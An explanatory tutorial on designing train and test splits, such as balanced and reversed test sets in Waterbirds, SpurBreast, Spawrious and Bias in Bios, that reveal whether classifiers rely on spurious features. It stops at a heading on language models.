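# How to build train and test splits that reveal reliance on spurious features

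## What is a shortcut-test split, and what question does it answer?

A shortcut-test split divides labelled data into a training set and a test set to find out whether a classifier relies on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Researchers normally train it on one set and score it on the other. In a shortcut-test split, they choose the sets so that the suspect feature accompanies the right answer in the training set but not in the test set.

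A classifier might be trained to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The class it has to predict is the *label*, written Y. Ducks and gulls mostly appear in front of water and woodland birds mostly in front of trees, so the classifier can often get the right answer from the background alone. The background is a *spurious attribute*, written A, which is a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but should not determine the prediction. The bird itself, including its bill, feet and plumage, is the *core feature*, the part of the input that should determine the prediction. A classifier that uses the background instead of the bird follows a *shortcut*, and it will label a duck in a forest as a landbird.

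*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines a label y and an attribute value a as spuriously correlated when P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y), meaning that knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Webbed feet and a lake both satisfy this inequality, so the person who sets the task has to decide that the feet are core and the lake is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), offers a practical basis for deciding, which is that core features still predict the label when the setting changes, while spurious ones tend not to. Its example is a cow, which usually appears on grass, standing in a desert.

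Standard training minimises the average error over the training examples, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this objective does not depend on which feature reduces the error. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, and a stretch of blue is a simpler pattern than the shape of a bill.

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass evaluation and be put into use. The Epic sepsis model, which many US hospitals adopted, scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured its AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is a coin toss). Excluding predictions made after clinicians had begun ordering tests or treatment for sepsis lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47, although the earlier predictions were also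 based on less data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found only a small drop for the rebuilt second version, from 0.82–0.92 across four health systems to 0.80–0.90, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 bird photographs, in these invented numbers:

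| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Landbird | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Each of the four inner cells is a *group*, which contains all the examples that share one label and one attribute value. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*, because their label and attribute rarely occur together. The other two are the majority groups.

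Waterbirds make up 20% of the collection but 90% of the photographs with water in them. A rule that answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water and "landbird" otherwise would be right on 960 of the 1,000 photographs. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) measures the strength of a spurious correlation as the accuracy of a classifier that relies solely on the spurious attribute. Here that accuracy is 96%, compared with 80% for answering "landbird" every time.

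The researcher sets aside 200 photographs at random for testing. On average, they will contain 36 waterbirds on water, 4 waterbirds on land, 4 landbirds on water and 156 landbirds on land. The background rule gets 192 of them right, which is 96% again. A classifier that recognised the birds themselves, and made mistakes on 4% of the photographs in every group, would also score 96%, so average accuracy does not distinguish the two. A larger random test set does not help, since it only reproduces the proportions of the collection more exactly.

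Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test set. If the shares are 18%, 2%, 2% and 78%, getting every example wrong in both minority groups, rather than every example right, lowers average accuracy by four percentage points.

Random splitting keeps the training and test sets from differing systematically, but a correlation already in the collection passes into both. *SpurBreast* (2025), a paper on a dataset of breast MRI scans, describes random splitting as the usual way to prevent spurious correlations from arising, which is true only in this narrow sense. If the collection contains such a correlation, a random split produces a *same-correlation test set*, in which label and attribute go together just as they did in training.

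One remedy is to report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, instead of the average. For the background rule it is 0%, even on the random test set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used this measure on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. They kept the official split, so the test set had the same correlation as the training set. A standard network reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on its worst group. A same-correlation test set can therefore expose a weak group if the attribute is recorded for every example and the minority groups are large enough to measure. CelebA is a large dataset, with 162,770 training images, but in a test set with only four waterbirds on land, one photograph changes that group's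 accuracy by 25 points.

### The basic design

A shortcut-test split leaves the training set skewed and breaks the correlation in the test set. The researcher might train on photographs in the table's proportions and then test on 50 from each group, finding or making the extra waterbirds on land. This gives a *balanced test set*, in which the attribute carries no information about the label. The background rule now scores 50% on average and 0% on its worst group, while the classifier that recognises birds still scores 96% on both. A *reversed test set* goes further and reverses the training correlation, so that most waterbirds stand on land.

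The classifier learned from data in which background and bird usually agreed. If it does well on test photographs where they agree and badly where they disagree, the background was deciding at least some of its predictions. If it does equally well in all four groups, it did not need the background on these test photographs. *UNMASK* distinguishes between the attributes that correlate with the label in the data and the correlations that the trained model uses. Counting photographs reveals the correlations, while the split tests whether the model uses one of them, for one named attribute at a time.

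Classifiers sometimes score almost as if they used only the attribute. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), uncorrected classifiers scored about 50% when averaged over the groups and almost 0% on the worst group. More often, the results fall between full reliance on the attribute and none. On Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto chosen backgrounds, a standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A network that used only the background would have scored close to zero on that group, so this one also used the bird, but not reliably enough when the background didn't match the bird's class.

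The 97.3% estimates accuracy on a test set with the same correlation as the training set. The Waterbirds test set shows each kind of bird equally often on water and on land, but Sagawa and colleagues weighted the four group accuracies by each group's share of the skewed training set before averaging them. An unweighted average over the test photographs would have been lower.

A low worst-group score doesn't show how well any model could have done on those examples, so some experiments train a second model on data without the correlation. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) did this with CelebA. One training set had 25, 4,975, 4,975 and 25 images in its four groups, so the attribute alone predicted the label for 99.5% of the images. The other had 2,500 images in each of three groups and 1,374 in the fourth. The paper tested both models on a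 set in which the attribute was evenly divided within each label, and it treats a substantially lower worst-group accuracy for the model trained on the skewed set as a simple sign of a shortcut.

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, gradually varied the test correlation. Their classifiers diagnosed peripheral artery disease from photoacoustic images, which map how tissue absorbs laser light. The spurious attribute was which of two scanners of the same model had taken the image. Even after the team corrected the known artefacts, a separate network could identify the scanner perfectly. The team controlled the correlation between scanner and disease, measured by the phi coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no correlation. A disease classifier trained at −0.5 did well on test sets with the same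 or a stronger correlation in the same direction, but its AUROC declined steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed. A classifier trained at 0 stayed stable throughout. Difficult test images probably don't explain the difference, because both classifiers were tested on the same images.

Most experiments divide their data into three sets. Researchers fit the model's parameters on the training set and use a *validation set*, held out of training, to choose settings, stopping time or model. The test set gives the final score after all those choices. Reliance on a shortcut can go unnoticed at each stage. The Waterbirds network that scored 60.0% on its worst test group had scored 100% on every group in training, because a large network can fit a few dozen exceptions without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Validation data with the same skew as the training data can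 also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. In the reproducibility study, choosing models by plain validation accuracy favoured those that used the shortcut.

### Class balance, group balance and joint balance

Researchers use "balanced" for several different properties, and the table below shows how they differ in the invented collection. Each row after the first shows what remains when the researcher discards photographs until that row's property holds.

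| Set | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 | 20 | 20 | 780 | 96% |
| Class balance | 180 | 20 | 5 | 195 | 94% |
| Joint balance | 5 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 68% |
| Group balance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

*Class balance* means equal numbers of examples per label, whatever their attributes. The second row is class-balanced, with 200 waterbirds and 200 landbirds, but the background rule works almost as well as before.

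*Joint balance* makes label and attribute independent while keeping the overall frequency of each. In the third row, waterbirds and water backgrounds each still make up 20% of the photographs, but waterbirds are now 20% of the photographs on each background. The set does not meet class balance, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds four to one. The background carries no information about the label, even though the background rule scores 68%, which is lower than the 80% from answering "landbird" every time.

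*Group balance* means equal numbers in every group, which also balances the classes and makes label and attribute independent. It raises the share of waterbirds from 20% to 50%, so it differs from joint balance unless the labels and the backgrounds were each already evenly divided.

Discarding examples is wasteful because group balance keeps only 80 of 1,000 photographs. The alternative is to keep every example and give each one a weight. For joint balance, the weight is P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), which is 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.02 = 8 for a waterbird on land and about 0.22 for a waterbird on water. For group balance, Sagawa and colleagues drew training examples from every group with equal probability, so examples from rare groups appeared repeatedly.

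A test set can be balanced without having any of these three properties. With 50 waterbirds and 200 landbirds on each background, the labels are unequal, the groups are unequal, and water is more common than it was in the collection, but the background still gives no information about the type of bird. Whether balancing the *training* data makes a model ignore the attribute is a separate question, and *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) warns against joint balancing as a default for that purpose.

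All of these operations act on a recorded attribute. A *confounder* is another variable, correlated with the label, that could explain a result otherwise credited to the core feature or to the named attribute. Suppose most of the waterbird pictures came from one photographer whose long lens blurred the background. Balancing water and land backgrounds would leave the blur correlated with the label. A classifier that used the blur would do well in all four groups, and the researcher would credit it with recognising birds. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the protocol for a system that grades prostate biopsies, gives a real example. It identifies the slide scanner as an important confounder, because different sites and scanners handled patients with different mixes of cancer grades. According to the protocol, the results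 will be too optimistic if the validation data share that bias. Once researchers record the scanner for each slide, they can treat it as a spurious attribute and build a split around it.

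## How do researchers fill the groups of the training and test sets?

A shortcut-test split needs a planned number of examples in every group, but natural collections usually have too few examples in which label and attribute disagree. If a group should make up a share q of the finished set, and the collection contains n examples of that group, the finished set can have at most n/q examples without repeating any. The group with the smallest n/q sets the limit. Balancing the groups therefore left only 20/0.25 = 80 of the 1,000 invented bird photographs, and a reversed set in which the two minority groups make up 45% each can have only 44. The rare photographs must also be divided between the training and test sets, because a photograph used for testing can't be used for training.

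Some researchers accept this limit and select from the examples they have. Others make the missing examples by pasting objects onto new backgrounds, generating whole images, or editing existing examples to change the attribute. Any of these methods can introduce a new cue, such as a visible edge around a pasted object or a clumsy sentence. The cue does little harm if it occurs equally often with every label. If it is correlated with the label in both the training and the test set, a classifier can rely on it and still do well on the test.

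### Composing images: Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing photo collections. The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which provides a species name and a mask of the bird's pixels for each photo. The backgrounds are scenes from Places.

The team classed seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and terns, as waterbirds, along with mallards, grebes, mergansers and a few others. It classed all remaining species as landbirds. Using the masks, the team cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background of either water (an ocean or a natural lake) or land (a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest). In the training set, it put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, it put half of each class on each background.

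The training set has these counts:

| | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 | 1,113 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 | 3,682 |
| Total | 1,241 | 3,554 | 4,795 |

Both classes follow the same 95/5 rule, but the minority groups differ in size because CUB has more landbirds than waterbirds. Land backgrounds also predict the class better than water backgrounds do, since 98% of images with a land background show landbirds, while only 85% of those with a water background show waterbirds.

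The counts are worth checking before reuse, because one widely used table swaps the group names. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, agree with the original paper that the smallest group is the 56 waterbirds on land. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the same four numbers but swap both the birds and the backgrounds, so the 56 appear as landbirds on water and the 3,498 as waterbirds on water. The mistake is easy to miss because, with both swapped, the table still shows most birds in their usual habitat. A researcher who relied on it to enlarge the rarest group would look for more landbirds on water, which already have 184 examples.

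In the test set, each background has 642 waterbirds and 2,225 landbirds, so the background gives no information about the label. The classes are still unbalanced, with about three and a half landbirds for every waterbird.

Sagawa and colleagues composed 642 test images of waterbirds on land, more than eleven times as many as in the training set. They point out that they could do this only because they were making the images themselves. For CelebA, they had no way to produce more photographs of blond men.

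#### Wrong labels and stray birds

Some Waterbirds labels are wrong. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, traced one set of errors to the script that assigned the classes. It searched species names for words such as "tern", which also occurs inside "Western", so it labeled landbirds such as the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. Alavi counts 2,483 true waterbirds, but the published waterbird counts for the training, validation and test sets add up to 2,663, so about 180 photographs, or 7% of the waterbird class, have the wrong label.

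These errors are systematic, because the script treated every photograph of a species the same way. A classifier can learn from the training set that meadowlarks count as waterbirds, and repeating this mistake on the test set would be scored as correct. If a classifier instead learned what waterbirds have in common and applied that to a meadowlark, its answer would be scored as wrong. Such answers would lower its accuracy in both waterbird groups, including the one that usually determines worst-group accuracy, even though the background did not cause them.

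*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) also reports that some landbirds had the waterbird label, and that some of the Places photographs already contain birds. If an image shows a sparrow pasted onto a lake with ducks, both answers are defensible, and a classifier that answers "waterbird" may have recognised a duck. The score would count this as reliance on the background. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues released a corrected version, but LaBonte and colleagues used the original because most published results use it. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

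Waterbirds also inherits label errors from CUB. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a paper on telling similar categories apart, reports that about 4% of CUB's species labels are wrong. The error rate in Waterbirds is probably lower, since mistaking one gull for another doesn't change the class.

#### What the paste leaves behind

Pasting a bird onto a new background leaves visible traces, such as a hard outline or light from the wrong side. Sagawa and colleagues pasted every bird, including the ducks on lakes, so a hard outline does not distinguish one group from another. If they had pasted only the rare combinations, the outline would have identified the minority groups.

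Traces of the original photo that are pasted in with the bird are harder to deal with. A loose mask can include a rim of real water around a duck, and a duck photographed while swimming has no visible feet on any background. Like the photographer's blur in the earlier example of a confounder, such traces would correlate with the label in all four groups, so the balanced test set would not reveal a model's reliance on them.

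Composing images is simpler when the attribute is a mark that researchers can add without cutting anything out. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues divided handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and put a small blue square in the corner of 99% of the first class and 1% of the second. For a reversed test set, they put the square on every digit from 5 to 9 and on none of the others. Alavi added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating to photographs of cats and dogs. In training, each mark agreed with the label 95% of the time. Because Alavi could add or remove each mark exactly, the same test photographs could be used for all 16 combinations of marks agreeing or disagreeing with the label, which keeps the difficulty of recognising the animals constant. Such marks are useful for checking that a test works, but they are simpler than most shortcuts in natural photographs.

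### Subsampling natural data: SpurBreast

Selecting from real examples avoids pasted edges, but the researcher has to find enough examples of each kind. *SpurBreast* starts from MRI scans of more than 900 patients with invasive breast cancer at one university hospital. Each scan consists of about 250 two-dimensional slices, and the task is to say whether a slice contains a tumour. *SpurBreast* leaves out a buffer zone of slices between those with a tumour and those without.

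Before building any training set, the team chose 150 patients at random for testing and kept slices with and without a tumour from each. Dividing the data by patient keeps nearly identical neighbouring slices from ending up in both training and test sets. It also helps to break the correlation between scanner and label, because each test patient supplies both kinds of slice from a single scanner.

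For training and validation, the team picked an attribute and used it to choose which slices to take from each patient. One attribute was the strength of the scanner's magnet, either 1.5 or 3 tesla. All the tumour slices came from patients scanned at one strength and all the tumour-free slices from patients scanned at the other. The two minority groups were therefore empty, and nothing in the training data shows whether the tumour or the magnet's strength determines the label.

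This selection has a price, as the team's training sets show (the last column is the second divided by the first):

| Attribute tied to the label | Training patients | Training images | Images per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 400 | 19,252 | 48 |
| Magnetic field strength | 400 | 9,562 | 24 |
| Menopausal status | 400 | 10,488 | 26 |
| Surgery type | 400 | 7,860 | 20 |
| Ethnicity | 200 | 4,974 | 25 |
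| Vertical flip | 500 | 24,138 | 48 |

The field-strength set has half as many images as the random one, even though both use the same number of patients. A patient who supplies tumour slices cannot also supply tumour-free ones, because those would belong to a group that has to stay empty. Because the team created the vertical flip themselves, by turning images upside down, they could use both kinds of slice from every patient.

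Other attributes were too rare to use. The team examined more than 100 recorded features, and most were unevenly distributed or had many missing values. Nipple retraction, for example, occurred in so few patients that a training set based on it would have been too small. More data from other patients would not have helped, because the rarest required group limits the size of the whole set.

Researchers who remove a correlation by selecting examples face an equally strict limit. One method that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested cuts every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, this keeps 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training photographs. On CelebA, where the smallest group is 1,387 blond men, it keeps 5,548 of 162,770 images, or 3.4%. The method keeps a larger share of CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity as the label and mentions of an identity group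 as the attribute. The smallest group there has 12,731 comments, so 50,924 of about 269,000 remain.

Sometimes the rare examples exist, but too few of them are in the test set. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. The official split puts about 90% of the pairs in the training set and keeps the test labels private. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the pairs with public labels and split them again, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The test set now has 886 examples from the rarest group, in which the second sentence follows from the first despite a negation word. It would have had about 150 if only 5% of the pool had been used for testing. However, the new split leaves only about half of the data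 for training.

#### Properties that come along with the selected one

SpurBreast builds an artificial training set from real images. Choosing patients by one attribute also selects for whatever correlates with it. The team notes that menopausal status affects breast density and is linked to age, and that the choice of surgery may depend on the disease itself. A classifier trained on the menopause set could therefore use age or breast density, and one trained on the surgery set might use something medically relevant.

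The same problem affects the field-strength set. Stronger magnets produce sharper images but also more artefacts, especially around metal implants, and the patients may differ too if the hospital sent different people to different scanners. All of these properties can be correlated with the label in training, but they no longer are in the test set, where each patient supplies both labels. Accuracy fell from 99% on the validation set to little more than 50% on the test set, so the classifier was clearly relying on something that the selection had introduced, but the fall alone doesn't identify the magnet as the cause. The team repeated the experiment ten times with different random patients and got the same result. This makes a sampling accident unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a property that always accompanies the stronger magnet, since that would have been present all ten times.

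### Generating images: Spawrious

A text-to-image model can produce combinations of subject and setting that no one has photographed, without masks or a stock of backgrounds. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) used one to make pictures of four dog breeds (bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis) in six settings (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow). The breed is the label and the setting is the spurious attribute.

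One team wrote a sentence with slots for dog breed, setting, fur colour, pose and time of day. The last three slots allow 72 combinations, so the images vary within each pairing of breed and setting. A program filled the slots at random and passed each sentence to Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate an image. The generator sometimes omitted parts of the description, including the dog, so a second model wrote a short caption for each image, and the team kept only images whose captions contained important keywords such as "dog". The benchmark has 152,064 images, with equal numbers of each breed.

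In half of the benchmark, the correlation between a pair of breeds and a pair of settings is 1 in training and −1 in testing. Lynch and colleagues call this arrangement "many-to-many". In its easy version, the training images always show bulldogs and dachshunds on dirt or in the jungle, and labradors and corgis in snow or on beaches. In the test images, the two pairs of breeds swap settings.

Over the whole training set, the setting does not distinguish a bulldog from a dachshund, so a classifier that used only the setting would get half of the training images right. A classifier could do better by using the setting to choose the pair of breeds and the dog to choose between them. That rule is right on every training image but wrong on every test image, so a classifier can score zero on the test set even if it uses the core feature.

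In the other half of the benchmark, called "one-to-one", the training correlation is strong but imperfect. Each breed has its own setting and also appears in a setting that all four breeds share. In the easy version, bulldogs are in the desert in 97% of their images in one part of the training data and 87% in another, and on the beach, the shared setting, in the rest. The percentages deliberately differ because some training methods are designed to detect correlations that vary between parts of the data and treat them as unreliable. In the test set, every bulldog is on dirt, which was the labradors' own setting in training.

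Both halves test classifiers on pairings of breed and setting that never occur in training. Waterbirds is less extreme because its training set includes at least 56 waterbirds on land. Researchers still use both datasets, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes experiments on each.

#### What the filter can miss

The caption filter was meant to catch images without a dog. A caption containing the word "dog" doesn't show that the breed is right or that the setting matches the sentence. If the generator drew corgis less reliably in snow than on a beach, corgis in snow would be harder to recognise for reasons unrelated to any shortcut.

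The filter could also introduce a new correlation. Suppose the captioning model tends to fail to detect white dogs in snow. The team would discard those images and generate others until it had enough, so the snow scenes would end up with fewer white dogs than the beach scenes, even though each group still had the planned number of images. Spawrious may not have either problem, but researchers who generate data can check for both by having people label a random sample from each pairing of breed and setting.

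Lynch and colleagues tried different pairings of breeds and settings, partly by random search, and sorted them into easy, medium and hard according to how well a standard classifier did on them. They offer no theoretical explanation for the differences, so a different kind of model may do badly on different pairings.

### Editing examples: Bias in Bios

Editing changes the spurious attribute of an existing example and leaves the rest alone. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) does this with the attorney and paralegal biographies in Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies used to study gender bias. The label is occupation, and the spurious attribute is gender.

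The original training data has 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys, but only 173 male and 973 female paralegals. Matton and colleagues wanted 1,000 biographies per occupation for training and 100 for validation, at several strengths of correlation between gender and occupation. A balanced set of that size needs 550 male paralegals, but selection alone could provide at most 2 × 173 = 346 paralegals of both genders. The most skewed set, in which 95% of the 1,100 paralegals are women, needs 1,045 female paralegals, 72 more than the data contains.

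The team therefore used unedited biographies where it had enough of them and filled the gaps by changing the gender of others. Claude Opus, a language model made by Anthropic, rewrote the pronouns, gendered nouns, titles and first names, including names inside email addresses. The team instructed it to leave everything else unchanged, even awkward phrasing, and allowed it to report that an edit was impossible. Separately, it removed the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal" from some biographies because they would have given away the answer.

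#### Checking the edits

A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged each rewrite. It saw only the original text, the rewrite and the intended change. If it rejected the rewrite, Claude Opus had one chance to correct it, and Claude Sonnet judged the result again. Each rewrite also had to pass five automatic checks:

- The text had changed.
- None of the three profession words remained.
- The gender markers that a program could detect agreed with the intended edit.
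- The rewrite was between 0.75 and 1.30 times as long as the original, in words.
- The rewrite did not contain a substitute job title from a list of banned ones.

The team discarded any rewrite that failed. These checks are good at catching a forgotten pronoun or a stray job title. They are less likely to catch a change in what the person does at work, which is the core feature here, so the team relies mainly on the judge for that. Both models come from the same company, so they may miss the same mistakes.

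Alavi's analysis gives an idea of how much such mistakes matter when researchers train on edited data. It concerns edits that are meant to remove one shortcut while another remains. Suppose the core feature agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, and the remaining shortcut agrees in a share ρ. A share δ of the edits accidentally reverses the core feature while the example keeps its old label. The core feature then agrees with the label in only p − δ(2p − 1) of the examples. In Alavi's simplified linear model, the classifier stays right when the two features disagree as long as this share is greater than ρ, which gives the tolerance

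δ* = (p − ρ)/(2p − 1).

With p = 0.99, the tolerance is about 4% when ρ is 0.95 and about 24% when ρ is 0.75. The formula assumes that the classes are the same size, that every training example is edited, and that features are independent of each other within each class, so it is only a guide for real language models. Alavi recommends checking a random sample of the accepted edits and dropping any type of edit whose error rate could plausibly exceed a set limit.

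#### Why both classes get the same number of edits

There were enough attorneys that the training set needed no edited biographies of them, but Matton and colleagues still used the same number of edited biographies for each occupation. They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that a language model leaves traces in the biographies it edits. They mention elsewhere that changing an attribute to one value may take a small substitution, while changing it to another may take a longer or less fluent rewrite.

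A balanced training set might need 500 male paralegals. Even if all 173 real ones were available, the other 327 would have to be edited biographies of women. If the attorneys' biographies were all unedited, only paralegals' biographies would show traces of editing. A classifier could use those traces as a new shortcut and get the 327 biographies right without using their descriptions of the work. If 327 of the attorneys' biographies are edited too, a trace of editing no longer favours either occupation.

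For the test set, the team arranged this by choosing its starting material carefully. It found 291 paralegals whose biographies contained no profession word and whose gender the editor could change or remove. It then chose 291 attorneys with the numbers of men and women reversed. The last column below gives the smallest number of gender edits that produces each set:

| Test set | Paralegals (men / women) | Attorneys (men / women) | Edits per occupation |
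|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 48 / 243 | 243 / 48 | 0 |
| Same correlation as in training | 15 / 276 | 276 / 15 | 33 |
| Balanced | 146 / 145 | 146 / 145 | 98 and 97 |
| Reversed | 276 / 15 | 15 / 276 | 228 |

All three test sets use the same 582 people, so harder biographies can't explain why a classifier does worse on the reversed set. Test sets selected from natural data rarely have this advantage.

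Equal totals still leave two gaps. The first is that the edits go in different directions: in the balanced set, the edited paralegals were changed from women to men, and the edited attorneys from men to women. If the team made no more edits than necessary, 98 of the 146 male paralegals are edited and none of the male attorneys are. Traces of editing therefore don't predict occupation on their own, but they do when combined with gender. A classifier could exploit this only if its training set had the same pattern. To rule it out, researchers would need the same proportion of edited examples in every group, which could mean rewriting some biographies without changing the gender.

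The second gap is in the share of biographies that were edited, which was 11% in the same-correlation set and 78% in the reversed set. Clumsy edits alone could therefore lower the score on the reversed set. This effect seems to have been small, since models trained on balanced data scored only about 0.01 to 0.02 lower in AUROC on the reversed set.

Discarding failed edits also changes who is in the data. A biography that mentions a women's college or a fraternity is harder to edit than one with a few pronouns, and the editor may declare the edit impossible. The remaining biographies would express gender mostly through words that are easy to replace, so the results may not carry over to texts where much of the content depends on gender.

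Researchers can vary some attributes without using a language model. In a second task, Matton and colleagues had models grade solutions to mathematics problems, and the spurious attribute was the user's opinion of the solution, stated in a sentence at the end. They could add "I think this solution is correct" or its opposite to any solution without changing anything else in the text.

The four methods compare as follows:

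| Method | Control gained | Realism lost | Typical artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing (Waterbirds) | Group sizes, within the supply of objects and backgrounds | Objects in unnatural places and light | Cut edges, remains of the old background, a second object in the new one |
| Subsampling (SpurBreast) | Which real examples enter each group | None in single examples, but an unnatural mix | Small sets, and other properties that accompany the selected one |
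| Generating (Spawrious) | Any combination that a sentence can describe | The whole image is synthetic | Missing or wrong objects, uneven filtering |
| Editing (Bias in Bios) | The same example with either attribute value | Rewritten passages | Traces of the editor, accidental changes to the core feature |

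## How can a test score separate shortcut use from ordinary difficulty?

A classifier may score 74% on a balanced test set because it relied on the spurious attribute for some examples or because the examples are hard. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by testing the classifier on several sets that are equally hard but differ in how often the attribute agrees with the label.

### The arithmetic of the three test sets

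Suppose there are two classes of equal size and the attribute agrees with the label in a fraction p of the training examples. A classifier that uses only the attribute is right exactly when the two agree, so its accuracy is p on a test set with the same correlation, 0.5 on a balanced one and 1 − p on a reversed one.

A classifier may also use the attribute only some of the time. If it follows the attribute on a share s of the examples and has accuracy c on the others, its expected accuracy is:

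- sp + (1 − s)c on the same-correlation set
- 0.5s + (1 − s)c on the balanced set
- s(1 − p) + (1 − s)c on the reversed set

The term (1 − s)c is the same on every set, so it cancels when researchers subtract one score from another. The gap between the same-correlation score and the reversed score is s(2p − 1). If p is 0.95 and the gap is 0.36, then s = 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, so the classifier followed the attribute on 40% of the examples.

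Here are three invented classifiers, with p = 0.95:

| Classifier | Same-correlation | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the attribute (s = 1) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Uses it on 40% of examples, 90% accurate on the rest | 92% | 74% | 56% |
| Never uses it, 74% accurate | 74% | 74% | 74% |

The last two classifiers score the same on the balanced set, but the one that uses the shortcut scores much higher than the other on the same-correlation set and much lower on the reversed set.

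A high score on the reversed set does not by itself show that a classifier ignores the attribute. The classifier may have learned to answer *against* the attribute, which can happen when researchers tune a method to a reversal they know is coming. It would then score higher on the reversed set than on the same-correlation set, so the gap (the same-correlation score minus the reversed score) would be negative.

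The formula rests on several assumptions. When classes are unequal, an uninformative attribute can agree with the label more than half the time, as in the jointly balanced bird collection, where the background rule scored 68%. The formula also treats s and c as constants, which requires above all that the test sets are equally hard. Suppose the reversed set contains blurrier photographs, which lower every classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points. A classifier that never used the background would then show a gap of 0.10, and the formula would wrongly give s = 0.11. Even with equally hard sets, the estimate of s needs a confidence interval, because each score comes from a limited number of examples.

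### Testing the same items under each correlation

The surest way to make the sets equally hard is to put the same items in all of them and change only the attribute. Matton and colleagues did this in both of their tasks. For the mathematics task, they took 1,300 competition problems and chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each. After every solution they added a sentence in which the user called it correct, called it incorrect or was unsure. The three test sets contain the same 2,600 solutions, with these numbers of each opinion:

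| Test set | Incorrect solutions (called correct / called incorrect / unsure) | Correct solutions (called correct / called incorrect / unsure) |
|---|---|---|
| Same-correlation | 33 / 1,235 / 32 | 618 / 65 / 617 |
| Balanced | 325 / 650 / 325 | 325 / 650 / 325 |
| Reversed | 618 / 65 / 617 | 33 / 1,235 / 32 |

The training data had the same proportions as the same-correlation set, so a solution was as likely to be correct when the user was unsure as when the user approved of it. The best rule that ignores the mathematics is to answer "incorrect" if the user called the solution incorrect, and "correct" otherwise. This rule is right on 95% of the same-correlation set (2,470 of 2,600 solutions), 50% of the balanced set (1,300) and 5% of the reversed set (130).

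The occupation task follows the same plan with the fixed pool of 582 edited biographies described earlier. Gender agrees with occupation in about 95% of biographies in the same-correlation set, half in the balanced set and 5% in the reversed set.

Shortcut use is harder to isolate in photographs, because a new background can make an object more difficult to recognise for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) added a control for this in *Noise or Signal*. They cut objects out of photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, and pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of its own class and onto one from a randomly chosen class. One of their networks scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 89.9% on same-class backgrounds and 75.6% on random-class ones.

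Accuracy was 20.7 points lower with random backgrounds than on the original photographs. It fell by 6.4 points even when the new background suited the object, so that part of the drop probably comes from the cutting and pasting. The other 14.3 points depend on which class the background came from, and Xiao and colleagues count only these as reliance on the background.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) applies the same idea to single images, using 23,176 composite pictures in which the bird, its position and its size stay fixed. Some swaps replace the background with one of the other type, and control swaps replace it with another of the same type. For three image encoders under one protocol, changing the type shifted the model's preference for its original answer 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as a control swap did. Much of the effect of changing the type therefore came from replacing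 the background at all. According to the paper, differences between scenes and traces of the pasting still limit conclusions about causes.

### What the gap looks like in language models

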